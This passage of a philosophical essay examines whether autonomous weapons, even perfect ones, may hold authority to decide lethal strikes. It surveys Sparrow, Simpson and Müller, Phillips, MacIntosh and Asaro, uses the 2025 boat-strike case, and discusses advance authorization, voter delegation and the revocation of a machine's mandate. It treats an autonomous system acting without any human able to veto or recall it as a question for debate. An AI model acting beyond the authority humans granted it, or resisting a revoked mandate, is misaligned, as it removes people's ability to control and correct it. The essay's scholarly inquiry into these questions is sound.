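So there would still be reason to demand an account of a perfect machine's strikes, but the demand is much stronger for some strikes than for others. If a strike correctly hits a rocket launcher in an empty field, no one has much to explain beyond the decision to fight.

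### Whom a court could try

In a 2007 argument about responsibility for a war crime, Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial, and Sparrow considers whom a court could fairly try when there was no human pilot.

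The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it will also eventually make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer does by firing a shell. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice.

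The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way that would leave us owing it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to escape their commanders' control but cannot be held responsible for them. He thinks a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He grants that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the pace of combat to force that person out of the decision.

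A perfect machine would never bomb the surrendering soldiers, so there would be no crime to try. Only Sparrow's broader condition would still apply, because it covers lawful killings too. It requires that someone accept responsibility for the decision to take an enemy's life, which he calls a minimal expression of respect for that enemy.

Simpson and Müller deny that Sparrow's gap exists. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think he and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone not quite competent to use it makes the giver responsible for the result. In the same way, they argue, those who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are responsible for whom it kills. This seems right about reckless deployment but less convincing when a commander had excellent evidence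 that the machine was safe.

Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap, in blame, and illustrate it with a bridge. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years brings down a properly built bridge, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to build for such a flood was better spent elsewhere. They call the reliability required of a system its tolerance level. For a weapon, the level might allow one non-combatant to be attacked for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for a death within that allowance if everyone had done their job.

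Whether such an allowance is fair depends on the risk to foreign civilians. Let r1 be a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human force, and r2 the risk from a force that includes the robots. Simpson and Müller require that

r2 < r1,

and that r2 be as low as technology allows. They also ask how the risk is shared. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will probably die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but does so by raising the risk to a million people to 1 in 100,000 while almost removing everyone else's. That million can object. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves ten expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think robots would resemble the second policy, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the foreign civilians less than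 before.

The comparison works only if robot attacks replace human attacks one for one. If a government attacks more often because attacks are safer, a civilian's total risk can rise even though each attack is more accurate. Simpson and Müller take seriously the related worry that wars would become more frequent, but they don't resolve it. They conclude "Regulate; don't ban", and a perfect machine would easily satisfy both their conditions.

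### Accepting liability without deciding

A state could close any gap in blame by finding a volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous robots do. Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the commander then has less force, since the person agreed to the arrangement. (Criminal guilt is an exception, because courts do not let one person volunteer to be guilty of another's crime.)

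Suppose the defence minister signs such a promise in January, and a machine selects and carries out 400 strikes during the year. In November a committee asks about the militia leader, and wants to know why the state attacked that house on that night. The committee is entitled to ask, and the minister has promised to answer and will resign if the answer is unsatisfactory. But the minister can say only that the machine chose the house. The minister accepted liability for all 400 strikes without deciding any of them, and so has no reasons of their own to give for this one.

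A captain who launches a strike without permission made the decision, has reasons for it and can be blamed, but was not entitled to order it. Lacking someone to blame is therefore a separate problem from lacking a decider with standing, and fixing one does not fix the other. A liability clause cannot ensure that every strike is ordered by someone entitled to order it.

The minister can answer for the strikes only to the extent that the minister decided on them, but adopting the machine was a decision too. The minister might say, "I adopted it because my staff made more mistakes, and I would do so again." That is the minister's own answer, and it may be all that anyone could reasonably ask about most of the 400 strikes. But it doesn't explain why the state risked a war with its neighbour that night.

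### Who may ask

An official might owe an answer to citizens, the courts, the bereaved or even the dead, and they do not all need the same thing. Citizens have the clearest claim to an answer if the official decides in their name. They can ask through their representatives whether the killing was wise as well as lawful, and they can vote the government out. A court can compel evidence, which a bereaved family usually cannot, but it generally considers only whether someone broke the law.

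The sister is a foreigner, without a vote or a seat on any committee. If the minister's duty to answer comes entirely from holding public office, she can read the reply but has no right to demand it. If the duty comes from infringing her brother's rights, her claim comes before the voters'. The second view seems closer to what most people think about the van, which is that its owner deserves an explanation before the rest of the village. But it gives less reason to reserve the decision to ministers, because the sister wants to hear from whoever decided, and it may not matter to her whether that was a minister or a captain.

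Her brother is dead, so nobody can give him an answer. If the state owed him anything, it concerned how the decision was made before he died. Perhaps it owed him consideration of his life by someone who could have justified the decision to him.

### What soldiers may claim of those who kill them

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins develop a claim of this kind for soldiers. To explain why a soldier who kills an enemy soldier does not wrong him, they start from a general duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist lawfully stopped by a foreign police officer has no complaint, because the tourist has given up, or "ceded", some rights so that the police can protect others. Soldiers likewise cede to enemy soldiers the right not to be attacked, within the rules of war, and gain permission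 to attack them in return. No soldier literally signs such an agreement, but they think it is the best model of the role that volunteers take on when they enlist.

On their account, soldiers cede this right only to beings that can have duties. Such a being must understand the value of a human life and weigh whether to use its permission to kill. They think a machine cannot do this, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. An enemy officer also cannot pass the permission on to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial papers is not thereby allowed to send them to another firm. An officer who leaves the choice of target to a machine therefore wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if each was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

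This would fill the gap in Sparrow's argument when the machine is perfect. If nobody can answer for the death, the soldier was killed by something to which he had ceded no right, and that is a wrong however accurate the attack. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins extend the point to civilians. They think civilians accept the risk of accidental death only from people who weigh it with proper reluctance.

The weak point is the imagined agreement. If soldiers could choose its terms, some would surely prefer an enemy machine that always recognized a surrender to a frightened nineteen-year-old who sometimes did not. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins reply that only a duty-bearer can receive the permission, whatever the soldiers might prefer. But then their argument rests on the machine's inability to bear duties, and the agreement adds almost nothing. They do not claim to have proved that soldiers on both sides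 have equal rights to kill each other, which their account assumes. They aim to explain why many people find killing by machine repugnant, and they mention that one of them does not find it worse than being killed by a terrorist.

The account also gives limited help with the militia leader. It covers soldiers of basically just states and irregular fighters who wear uniforms and obey the laws of war, and a man who shells towns may be neither. Even if it does cover him, it supports only the requirement that a person choose the target, which a missile officer on a submarine could meet just as well as a minister could.

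### Fewer deaths or someone to ask

Suppose a ministry's staff wrongly kill 40 civilians a year, and each time an official must answer for the death, may face punishment, and helps ensure that the family is compensated. A machine would wrongly kill ten a year, but nobody would answer for those deaths. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, asks how to weigh such a reduction in harm against the value of putting wrongs right.

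Eggert thinks putting wrongs right has value in itself. If two worlds contained equal amounts of harm, the one where someone could be held accountable for it would be better. But she thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm just so that there are wrongdoers to hold accountable. Accountability matters because people have rights, and those rights give us a stronger reason to prevent the harm. She leaves open how to weigh accountability against preventing harm, and allows that the balance may differ from case to case.

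Thirty extra deaths a year seems far too many to accept for the sake of having someone to ask, and I doubt many bereaved families would disagree. With a perfect machine, the case for accountability is weaker still, because every killing would be justified and would only need explaining. Eggert also notes that compensation does not require anyone to be morally responsible, so a state could pay the families of people killed by a machine. It would mainly lose the ability to give reasons for the deaths. To keep that where it matters, the ministry could let an official decide the few strikes where much is left to explain, and leave the rest to the machine. This would take some time, and cause some errors if the official overruled the machine, but it would probably lead to far fewer than 30 extra deaths a year.

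### The second strike of 2 September 2025

All of this assumes that a named human decider will answer for the death, and the boat strikes near Venezuela are a reason to doubt that. The first missile on 2 September left two men clinging to an overturned hull. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that they drifted for about 45 minutes while Admiral Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, asked his senior lawyer whether US forces could legally attack again. Bradley then ordered the second strike, which killed them. People who saw the video told Turse that the men had waved. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said that Bradley had not taken this for a "two-arm surrender".

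The evidence that Hegseth had delegated engagement authority to Bradley comes from later statements by Hegseth and the White House, not from a published order. Hegseth had wanted to own the responsibility for the first strikes. He told reporters that he learned of the second strike a couple of hours later, according to Military Times (2025), and that Bradley had made "the correct decision". He also said that Bradley had "complete authority" to order the second strike, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike*. President Trump said that he would not have wanted a second strike, Baird Maritime reported.

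Accounts also conflicted over what Hegseth had ordered beforehand. The Washington Post reported a spoken order to kill everybody on board, and Hegseth called its reporting fabricated. In The Nightly's *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors*, five US officials gave a narrower account, in which he had ordered a strike that would kill the people on the boat and destroy it.

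The Washington Times (2025) reported that lawmakers of both parties wanted a full accounting because they feared the strike was a war crime. Legal experts in PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) said that firing on the survivors would have been a crime. Congressional committees opened investigations, and Bradley briefed lawmakers in private. A lawmaker told Turse that Bradley had said that the lawyer considered the strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected. Special Operations Command would confirm only that Bradley had sought legal advice "and then made a decision".

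Congress was entitled to ask, and within three months the White House had named an official, but the public still had very little of an answer. Hegseth defended the second strike as Bradley's decision, and he could not have had his own reasons for ordering it because he heard about it hours later. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth backs ‘hero’ admiral who ordered second strike* quotes him as standing by Bradley and "the combat decisions he has made", which supported Bradley without taking responsibility for the decision. Bradley gave some account behind closed doors, but the public learned mostly that a lawyer had approved the strike. The approval explains why Bradley thought he was allowed to fire, but not why he thought two men in the water had to die.

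A year later, much of the record was still secret. In August 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress its annual report on civilian casualties. *Total Whitewash* (Turse 2026) cites two officials who said the report counted no civilians killed in the 2025 boat strikes, although a senior officer had said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack might have been human trafficking victims. In *One Year and 227 Deaths Later, the Public Still Doesn’t Have Answers* (2026), POGO complained that the administration had "stonewalled" lawmakers and called for public hearings. The Pentagon had also refused to release video that allegedly shows US forces killing shipwreck survivors.

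The courts have got somewhat further. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, gave the government two weeks to hand over the secret legal memo behind the campaign, so that he could decide in private whether to publish it. *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that he rejected two of the government's claims of privilege. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), he found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its effective law on the strikes, which had by then killed 234 people. Publishing the memo would show why government lawyers thought the campaign was legal, but probably not why Bradley fired on the survivors.

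The case is a poor test of whether someone must account for a justified killing, because many people think this one was a crime, which a perfect machine would not have committed. It is better evidence about delegation. Hegseth could lawfully pass the decision to Bradley, if the White House is right, but afterwards each man could answer for only part of what happened. A rule that names an official must also settle who will answer for the decisions that official delegates.

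A defender of machines could add that Congress would have learned more in an afternoon from a targeting system's complete log than it did in months of asking. That is probably true of the facts, though Congress would have had no one to censure or remove. In this case, however, having someone it could censure or remove has not yet been enough for Congress to get the reasons.

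## Whether a machine can be given the authority

Nobody has standing by nature. The defence minister may approve the strike on the militia leader because a head of government appointed the minister under rules that a legislature passed, and the captain could approve it too if the minister delegated the power. If standing always comes from someone else's act, it is hard to see why the same kind of act could not give it to a machine. Anyone who defends premise 4 of the argument from standing, which denies that a machine can hold an office or answer for a death, has to respond to this objection.

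A state could make a machine its deputy, with the power to decide on strikes itself. Alternatively, an official could approve a class of strikes in advance and use the machine to carry them out, like a missile with a very long flight. In the second case, the machine needs no standing because the official exercised their own when they approved the strikes.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, sees little that is philosophically new in deputizing a machine. He compares sending a robot into battle to sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case someone deputizes an agent they don't directly control, a practice that law and morality have long regulated. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, adds that commanders routinely leave decisions about life and death to subordinates, and cannot say in advance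 who will die, how or when.

The law also gives powers to things that are not people. A company can own land and sign contracts, but its directors and employees always exercise those powers for it. A machine deputized to make lethal decisions would hold a power that no person exercised. A legislature could probably still pass a statute granting that power, but the statute would not settle whether the killings were legitimate.

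### Who went to war?

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, tests the idea on a system that does everything right. He distinguishes weapons that soldiers send into an existing war from weapons that a state leaves in place beforehand to decide for themselves whom to fight, when and where, and he objects to the latter.

In his ideal case, a country at peace has a system that watches armed groups around the world. The system combines more intelligence than any person could have read and correctly finds that one group is about to attack and that diplomacy will not prevent it. It may notify the military, but the machines move too fast for anyone to respond, and nobody could change their course anyway. They identify civilians, decide whom to capture and whom they have to kill, and keep civilian deaths to a minimum. They end the threat, and the country loses none of its own people.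 Human soldiers arrive afterwards to take charge of the prisoners and occupy the area.

Phillips asks "Who went to war here?", since the government knew nothing of the fighting until it had begun. He argues that the will of the state was absent, so nobody can say that the state decided on war, and that on the usual understanding of legitimate authority only a state that represents its citizens may start one. He concludes that such a system cannot be a legitimate authority, even in principle. He also worries that if no state went to war, the laws of war might not protect the people caught in the fighting. That worry seems less serious, because the usual legal test for a conflict with an armed group depends on how organized the parties are and how intense the fighting is.

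Phillips himself raises the obvious reply that the state authorized the system. The state did not foresee this war, but it gave the system the authority to protect its interests. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility provide some legal precedent. They treat the conduct of any state organ as the state's act, and an organ can be any "person or entity" with that status in the state's own law. A legislature could presumably give a targeting system that status. But the articles determine when a state is responsible for what its agents do, even when those agents exceed their authority, so the captain's unauthorized launch would also be the state's act. The articles therefore cannot show that the machine had standing, unless the captain had it too.

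Phillips answers the reply differently. Quoting MacIntosh, he says that the defenders of these weapons want wars in the name of justice rather than wars that carry out a nation's political will. This answer is weak, because a legislature need not share their motives and could authorize the system for ordinary national defence.

His argument about vetoes is better. He follows Benbaji's division of authority and holds that the society in whose name a state fights must be able to veto the war, as must the people the war is meant to help. If the people of Kuwait had objected to the American campaign of 1991, that would have counted against it. In the ideal case, neither group can use its veto because nobody can object in time.

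Phillips values the veto mainly as evidence. A society's rejection of a war fought in its name suggests that the government may be acting for private reasons, and the intended beneficiaries usually know best what the benefit is worth to them. This argument doesn't apply when we stipulate that the war is just. In that case, the veto matters only if it matters in its own right, as Vicky's refusal of Rachel's help did.

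The lack of a veto is also a design choice. A machine can pick its own targets and still wait an hour for the cabinet to object, or stop whenever the legislature orders it to. When there is no time to wait, a human commander has much the same problem, since an officer who shoots down an incoming missile does not consult the public either. But Phillips is right that authorizing a system is different from deciding to go to war, and the government in his case had only authorized the system.

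### Would machines perfect the rule of law?

Phillips also considers dropping the requirement of authority instead of ruling out the machine. If a war is just in every other respect, perhaps it should not matter who or what starts it, and whoever can fight it best should do so. Wars begun by proper authorities have often been unjust, and he finds it hard to imagine that a competent machine, free of human influence, would have started the Iraq War. He does not decide whether the requirement should be dropped.

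MacIntosh argues that using robots would perfect the rule of law, which is supposed to let people live under principles that officials apply impartially. Human officials are biased, they tire, and they cannot work out everything their principles imply. He thinks robots could be "unbiased and tireless engines of legal purpose". Fallible people would still write the programs, but they could do it at leisure, with colleagues, overseers and interest groups checking the work. He gives the example of a state that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears its allies will use the weapons to avenge past religious conflicts. If the state sent autonomous weapons it had programmed itself, it might break the cycle of revenge.

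*Fire and Forget* opposes the common demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons and asks for "meaningful moral control" instead. It argues that, given a choice between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only the deserving, we would pick the robot. We surely would, but preferring one decider's results does not settle who is entitled to decide. We would also pick a good captain over a bad minister to judge the strike on the militia leader, and most of us would still think the captain had no right to launch it.

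The rule of law requires applying laws correctly, but it also depends on who applies them, as with the professor and the judge. MacIntosh himself relies on this kind of division of roles when he describes a legal system in which legislators make laws, judges interpret them, and the police enforce them but may not legislate. A perfect machine could fit into that system as a judge or a police officer. The machine in Phillips's ideal case does more than administer a decision, because nobody had decided that the country should fight this group.

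MacIntosh suggests using chance to settle questions that the law leaves open. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties propose until it finds one it can defend using statutes and precedents. He thinks people might find its verdicts perfectly plausible if nobody knew how it worked. A machine built this way could draw a number between two and three to settle how many townspeople an attack must save for each civilian it kills. Any number it drew would be defensible, but the public might still want to make the choice.

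MacIntosh is also stricter than his slogan about tireless engines suggests. He would let a device choose its own behaviour only if it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the setting where it works. He thinks this takes a full moral agent, one that can justify its choices to others, learn from its mistakes and have ends of its own. It would probably also have to care about those ends. Such a machine might be able to hold an office, but it would have interests that everyone else had to respect, perhaps including a right to vote. MacIntosh concedes that this might remove the original reason for building it.

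### Asaro on delegation

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, claims instead that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to initiate lethal force to an automated process. That authority must stay with a person who has a duty to make a considered and informed decision. Asaro supports the claim with arguments from law, accuracy and principle, and rejecting one of them does not require rejecting the others.

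The legal argument is that the law of war presupposes human fighters. To decide whether a civilian has joined the hostilities, for instance, a soldier has to ask whether the act is harmful enough, whether it causes the harm directly, and whether the civilian means it to support one side against the other. These are questions of interpretation. Asaro adds that commanders may pass their authority only to another responsible human, whom they must then supervise. But the drafters of these rules were writing when all fighters were human, so their assumption is weak evidence of a prohibition. The rule about commanders would stop them from delegating authority to a machine, but not from using one as a weapon. Asaro thinks the law already implies a ban and wants a treaty to make it explicit, so a state that disagrees does not yet face an explicit prohibition.

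Asaro's argument from accuracy is that no known program can weigh conflicting legal perspectives, and that most attempts to automate administrative justice have made it worse. He wrote this more than a decade ago. Language models can now set out rival readings of a rule, though that does not show that they would apply it well in a war. In any case, the objection would not apply to a perfect machine.

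Only the argument from principle still applies to a perfect machine. Asaro holds that no level of performance would give a machine the authority to kill. He argues that human judgment is part of what justice is, so a killing is arbitrary unless a person has reasoned about it, and a machine that outperformed everyone should advise that person. But an arbitrary killing is usually one without a good reason, and a perfect machine would kill only when there was a good reason. Asaro needs "arbitrary" to mean that no human considered the case, which is very close to the conclusion he is trying to prove.

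Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, identify a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions, which includes those that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that the chain of authorization for these decisions must end in a human who takes part in deciding. Their reason is that only a human can bear responsibility and be open to sanction or removal, not that humans decide better. If the chain ends in an algorithm, nobody can be held responsible, and adding a second algorithm to review the first does not change that.

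A defender of the statute could reply that the chain does lead to somebody, since it runs from the machine up to the minister, and then to the legislature and the voters who authorized it. Engin and colleagues anticipate a similar objection, that humans have made the decision if they wrote the rules. They answer that no rule written beforehand can adequately cover these decisions, so writing the rule does not amount to making the decision. This answer works for judgments that nobody can specify in advance, but it doesn't obviously work for a killing that belongs in the core only because it is irreversible. For example, an order to kill the militia leader if he sleeps in a certain house on Thursday specifies nearly everything, even though its effects are about as irrevocable as those of any order can be.

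### Four forms of advance authorization

This suggests judging an advance authorization by how much it leaves open. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a similar approach in American administrative law. Agencies often know more than the legislature that created them and may drift from its purposes. Congress must therefore give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and for questions of major importance it has to be very explicit about what it is handing over. Caputo suggests that people might keep some matters for themselves or for closely supervised systems, and mentions the military use of autonomous AI as one. (American courts have applied the intelligible-principle test leniently, so a mandate that passed it could still be very open.)

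Four forms of authorization, applied to the war with the militia, leave progressively more to the machine.

| Form | Example | What the official settles | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | Kill the militia leader this week, anywhere outside the neighbour's capital, if no more than four civilians would die | Who is to die, for what reason and at what cost | Where he is, when to strike, and how many others are present |
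| Target type in a set area and hour | Destroy any rocket launcher in one valley between midnight and four | What kind of target, where and when | Which objects are launchers |
| Standing defensive rule | Shoot down anything that is about to hit the border towns | What to protect and what counts as an attack | Whether an attack has begun, and what to shoot at |
| Open mandate | Remove threats to the country | That the country should have such a system | Who is a threat, whether force is needed, and whether to risk a war |

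If the minister names the target, he has clearly decided on the leader's death, even if the machine takes three days to find him. MacIntosh holds that the difference between a weapon that hits within seconds and one that hits hours, days or years later "is merely one of degree". That is true of the delay itself, but a longer delay gives the facts more time to change, and the leader may have agreed to a ceasefire before the machine finds him. MacIntosh accepts that new facts can make it right to reconsider, and he blames the harm that landmines do on the people who laid them without planning to deactivate them. An order against a named target therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it.

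The minister does not know who the four civilians are, and would not know if a captain carried out the order instead of a machine. But the minister has decided that the leader's death is worth up to four civilian deaths, which is a decision about those civilians even though it does not identify any of them.

An order to attack a type of target names nobody, but it can leave very little to judgment. The American Mind points out that a Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, requires designers to confine each engagement by an autonomous weapon to a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. The piece contrasts warships in the Taiwan Strait, where the targets are large and obvious and there might be few civilian vessels, with the streets of Tehran. It would have a human authorize every engagement in Tehran because fighters are harder to tell from civilians in a city, a difficulty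 that a perfect machine would not have. The limits on time and place also let the commander foresee what sort of people will die and roughly how many, so whoever gives the order has decided those deaths in much the way that an artillery officer does.

A standing defensive rule has no end date, and the enemy's behaviour determines when it applies. If it covers only incoming rockets, it usually involves no decision to kill. MacIntosh describes a wider rule for an aircraft carrier, under which a machine shoots down anything on its radar that does not identify itself as civilian, starting with whatever is large, fast and very close. People may die under that rule, but the officer who adopts it has decided that anyone who flies at the ship without identifying themselves as civilian will be shot down. The rule is more worrying near a border. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous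 weapons*, recounts a scenario of Sparrow's in which armed machines wait just outside a hostile state while that state's own machines shadow them from inside. A rule written for defence could then start a war that neither government had chosen.

In Phillips's ideal case, the state gave the system an open mandate. The official signed that mandate and would sign it again, but still has not decided anyone's death.

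### Where the official's decision runs out

An official decides a death when the order already contains the reason for the killing. If the order states whom to kill and why that is justified despite the harm it will do, the machine only has to find out whether the facts fit. The official is no longer deciding the deaths once the machine must supply part of the reason, by settling how grave a threat must be, how many civilian deaths are acceptable to remove it, or whether to risk a war. The official can decide a death without knowing who will die. The amount of work left to the machine doesn't determine who decides either, since finding one man in a country of millions takes far more work than shooting down a rocket.

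On this test, a cabinet that requires two townspeople saved for each civilian killed has decided the strikes that follow from that figure, but a cabinet that tells the machine to use whatever figure is reasonable has not. The wording of an order can therefore determine whether the cabinet has decided the strikes made under it. "Shoot down anything approaching the towns faster than a given speed" leaves the machine a question of fact. "Shoot down anything with hostile intent" is a less clear case, and "act against hostile groups" is an open mandate even if it is called defensive.

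MacIntosh would point out that human subordinates receive orders this open all the time. A general tells a colonel to secure a valley and leaves the rest to the colonel, but nobody thinks the general has then decided each death there. The colonel decided them, and had the standing to do so because the general delegated it. When the order specifies a named target, a type of target or a tight defensive rule, the machine can remain a means. An open mandate works only if the machine is a deputy, so unlike the narrower orders, it depends on the disputed claim that a machine can hold standing.

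The speed of autonomous weapons is a practical reason to settle these matters early. Williams argues that regulators concentrate on the start of hostilities and the attack on a target, and that machines will soon act too fast for anyone to intervene at either point. He wants democracies to debate questions that arise earlier, such as which missions suit autonomous weapons and whether to accept some military disadvantage for the sake of accountability. A legislature that debated the wording of an order would be doing roughly what he proposes.

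### If the voters choose the machine

So far officials have delegated these decisions, but the case is harder for a defender of standing if the public does so. Suppose that after a long and honest campaign, 70 per cent of voters choose to give a machine every decision about strikes. They have studied the evidence and know that the machine never errs about whom to attack and when. The ballot paper states plainly that the machine may start a war, so the voters' authorisation is as explicit as Caputo's administrative lawyers could require.

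MacIntosh writes that an unfeeling robot "might be fit to rule us, but not to cast votes with ...". Voting adds up what people want, and the robot wants nothing. It could still work out which rules would best serve people's ends if they told it what those ends were. The voters would therefore have to specify how many townspeople an attack must save for each civilian killed, or accept whatever number the machine came up with.

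Estlund requires that authority be acceptable to every qualified point of view. A 70 per cent vote in favour of giving a machine authority is not enough to meet this requirement, because the other 30 per cent may have reasonable doubts. The requirement excludes the machine only while such doubts remain possible.

On Dorfman and Harel's view, the vote to use the machine would be a public decision, but the strikes that followed would not, so the attack on the militia leader would not be the citizens' own. They say that this lack of public character bears on the legitimacy and desirability of using algorithms in place of public officials. That wording allows that saving many lives could outweigh it.

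The vote is best understood as the consent of the people whom a war protects. If Vicky may refuse Rachel's help, she may presumably also tell Rachel to step in whenever Rachel thinks it right. But if the border towns voted against the machine while the rest of the country voted for it, it is unclear whose consent the machine has.

If voters chose to give a machine the authority, the rule of responsible command would still apply, since voters in one country cannot release their army from a treaty. The government would still need officers to answer for the machine, though they would not have to choose its targets. Answerability would suffer more, because an electorate cannot resign and officials called before a committee would say that the public had chosen the machine. The state could still compensate the bereaved.

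None of these sources of standing clearly forbids the vote. A defender who still wants to forbid it has to argue that there are some powers a public may not give away, but a 1983 vote in the Marshall Islands is an awkward precedent for that claim. Voters there approved a compact that gives the United States full authority over the islands' defence, and the officials who make those decisions answer to American voters, not to the islanders. If a public may hand its defence to people who don't answer to it, a defender who objects to handing it to a machine would have to argue that the machine answers to nobody at all, not just that it doesn't answer to that public.

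The voters' ability to change their minds matters more. Engin and colleagues argue that a decision loses legitimacy if it prevents future publics from contesting it, because they took no part in it and could not undo it. A child who was eight at the time of the vote would grow up under a power that no election could remove. Vicky's consent is also revocable, since she can tell Rachel to stop at any time. Estlund, too, thinks that people must have room to change their minds, even about a justification that everyone accepts today. The electorate therefore lacks the authority to make such a decision final, but a vote that the next parliament could reverse would require no more authority than an ordinary statute does.

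The right to revoke has to work in practice. The ministry would need people who can still choose targets, and the machine would have to stop when told to. MacIntosh gives reasons for making some weapons impossible to recall. An enemy could hack the radio link that carries the recall signal, and some threats deter only if nobody can call them off. These reasons mostly concern particular weapons on particular missions. A state can launch a missile that it cannot call back and still end the programme that launched it. A doomsday weapon is different because it is built to fire on provocation whatever anyone then wants, so the next electorate could not safely count on switching it off.

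A perfect machine could correctly predict that revoking its mandate would be a mistake. Suppose the voters revoke it the day before the machine would have struck the militia leader, and the shelling kills another dozen townspeople while the ministry plans its own attack. The machine could have told the voters in advance how many would die. If the argument from standing is right, the decision was still theirs and the machine has to stop. The civilians in the house with the leader had no vote on granting the mandate or revoking it.

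## Choosing which strikes to reserve, and to whom

If an official's order leaves a machine only questions of fact, the official has already made the decision. Someone who accepts the argument from standing can therefore let machines carry out many strikes under advance authorization, and reserve only those that raise a question no one with the standing to decide it has settled. Whoever drafts the rule has to list those strikes and name an official for each. The list will depend on whether the drafter cares about standing or accuracy.

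### What a strike commits the country to

Standing is a reason to reserve strikes that would commit the nation to consequences its representatives have not yet accepted on the public's behalf. The clearest example is a strike that starts a war or brings a new state into one, because the whole country bears the retaliation.

Killing another state's political leader comes close to starting a war. Even if no war follows, it removes someone who could have signed a peace agreement, and other governments may conclude that leaders are now fair targets. American presidents have issued executive orders banning assassination since the 1970s, but the current order does not define the word, and any president can change it.

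Killing a named person outside a battlefield belongs on the list for a different reason. Soldiers on a battlefield attack whoever is fighting them, but a state that picks out one man in a country where nobody is fighting, based on a file about his past, is doing something closer to sentencing him without a trial. Such a strike also extends the war to a new place. Rosen, a former member of the Obama White House staff, writes in the doctoral thesis *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare* that every strike outside clearly defined conflict zones "chipped away at the legal guardrails".

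The decision to accept many civilian deaths is on the list even if a cabinet has already fixed how many townspeople an attack must save for each civilian it kills. Ministers who chose that ratio with four deaths in mind might not apply it to four hundred, so a strike far larger than any they considered should be referred back to them. Using a nuclear weapon can raise all of these questions at once, and it also commits people too young to vote.

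Small strikes can also commit a country if there are enough of them. The American attacks on suspected drug boats, which began near Venezuela and spread to the eastern Pacific, killed a few people at a time and 234 in all by the end of September 2026. A rule applied to each strike separately might have reserved none of them after the first. A drafter can address this by reserving the first strike of any new kind and setting a cumulative death toll at which the whole campaign goes back for review to the official who approved it.

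### Easy shots and hard shots

A drafter who cares about accuracy would instead reserve the strikes that are hardest to judge. Ramos draws the line this way, regardless of who the target is. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. He wants people to make the decision in a city street, where a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to fire.

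Suppose the president of the neighbouring state is fishing alone from a small boat on the open sea, where Ramos trusts machines most. He is easy to identify and nobody else is at risk. A rule based on difficulty would leave the decision to strike to the machine, even though killing him could start a war, whereas a rule based on standing would reserve it to the head of government.

An incoming missile is the reverse case, because the identification is very hard but nothing political is left to decide. The missile may arrive with decoys, and the defenders may have ten seconds to tell which object carries the warhead. The country settled long ago that it would defend its towns, so standing does not require an official to approve the shot. Difficulty is a reason to reserve a strike to people only while people are better at the hard cases, and a minister is unlikely to be the better decider in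 ten seconds.

A mistaken defensive shot can still have grave political consequences. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The decision to defend the ship did not commit the country to anything new, but the error could have. A drafter might reasonably require a person to confirm such shots wherever airliners fly, in order to improve accuracy. The drafter should record this reason so that a later drafter can drop the requirement if machines make it unnecessary.

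If the machine were perfect, the president in the fishing boat would still be on the list after every entry based on difficulty had been removed, because he wasn't put there for being hard to identify.

### Which official

According to the consent argument for authority in war, the people who suffer the consequences of fighting should have a say in it. This suggests that the decision to strike should go to the lowest-ranking official who is responsible for everyone on the state's own side whom it will harm. A captain may risk the captain's own unit but not the unit in the next valley. A theatre commander, who directs all the forces in a region, may risk both units but not the capital.

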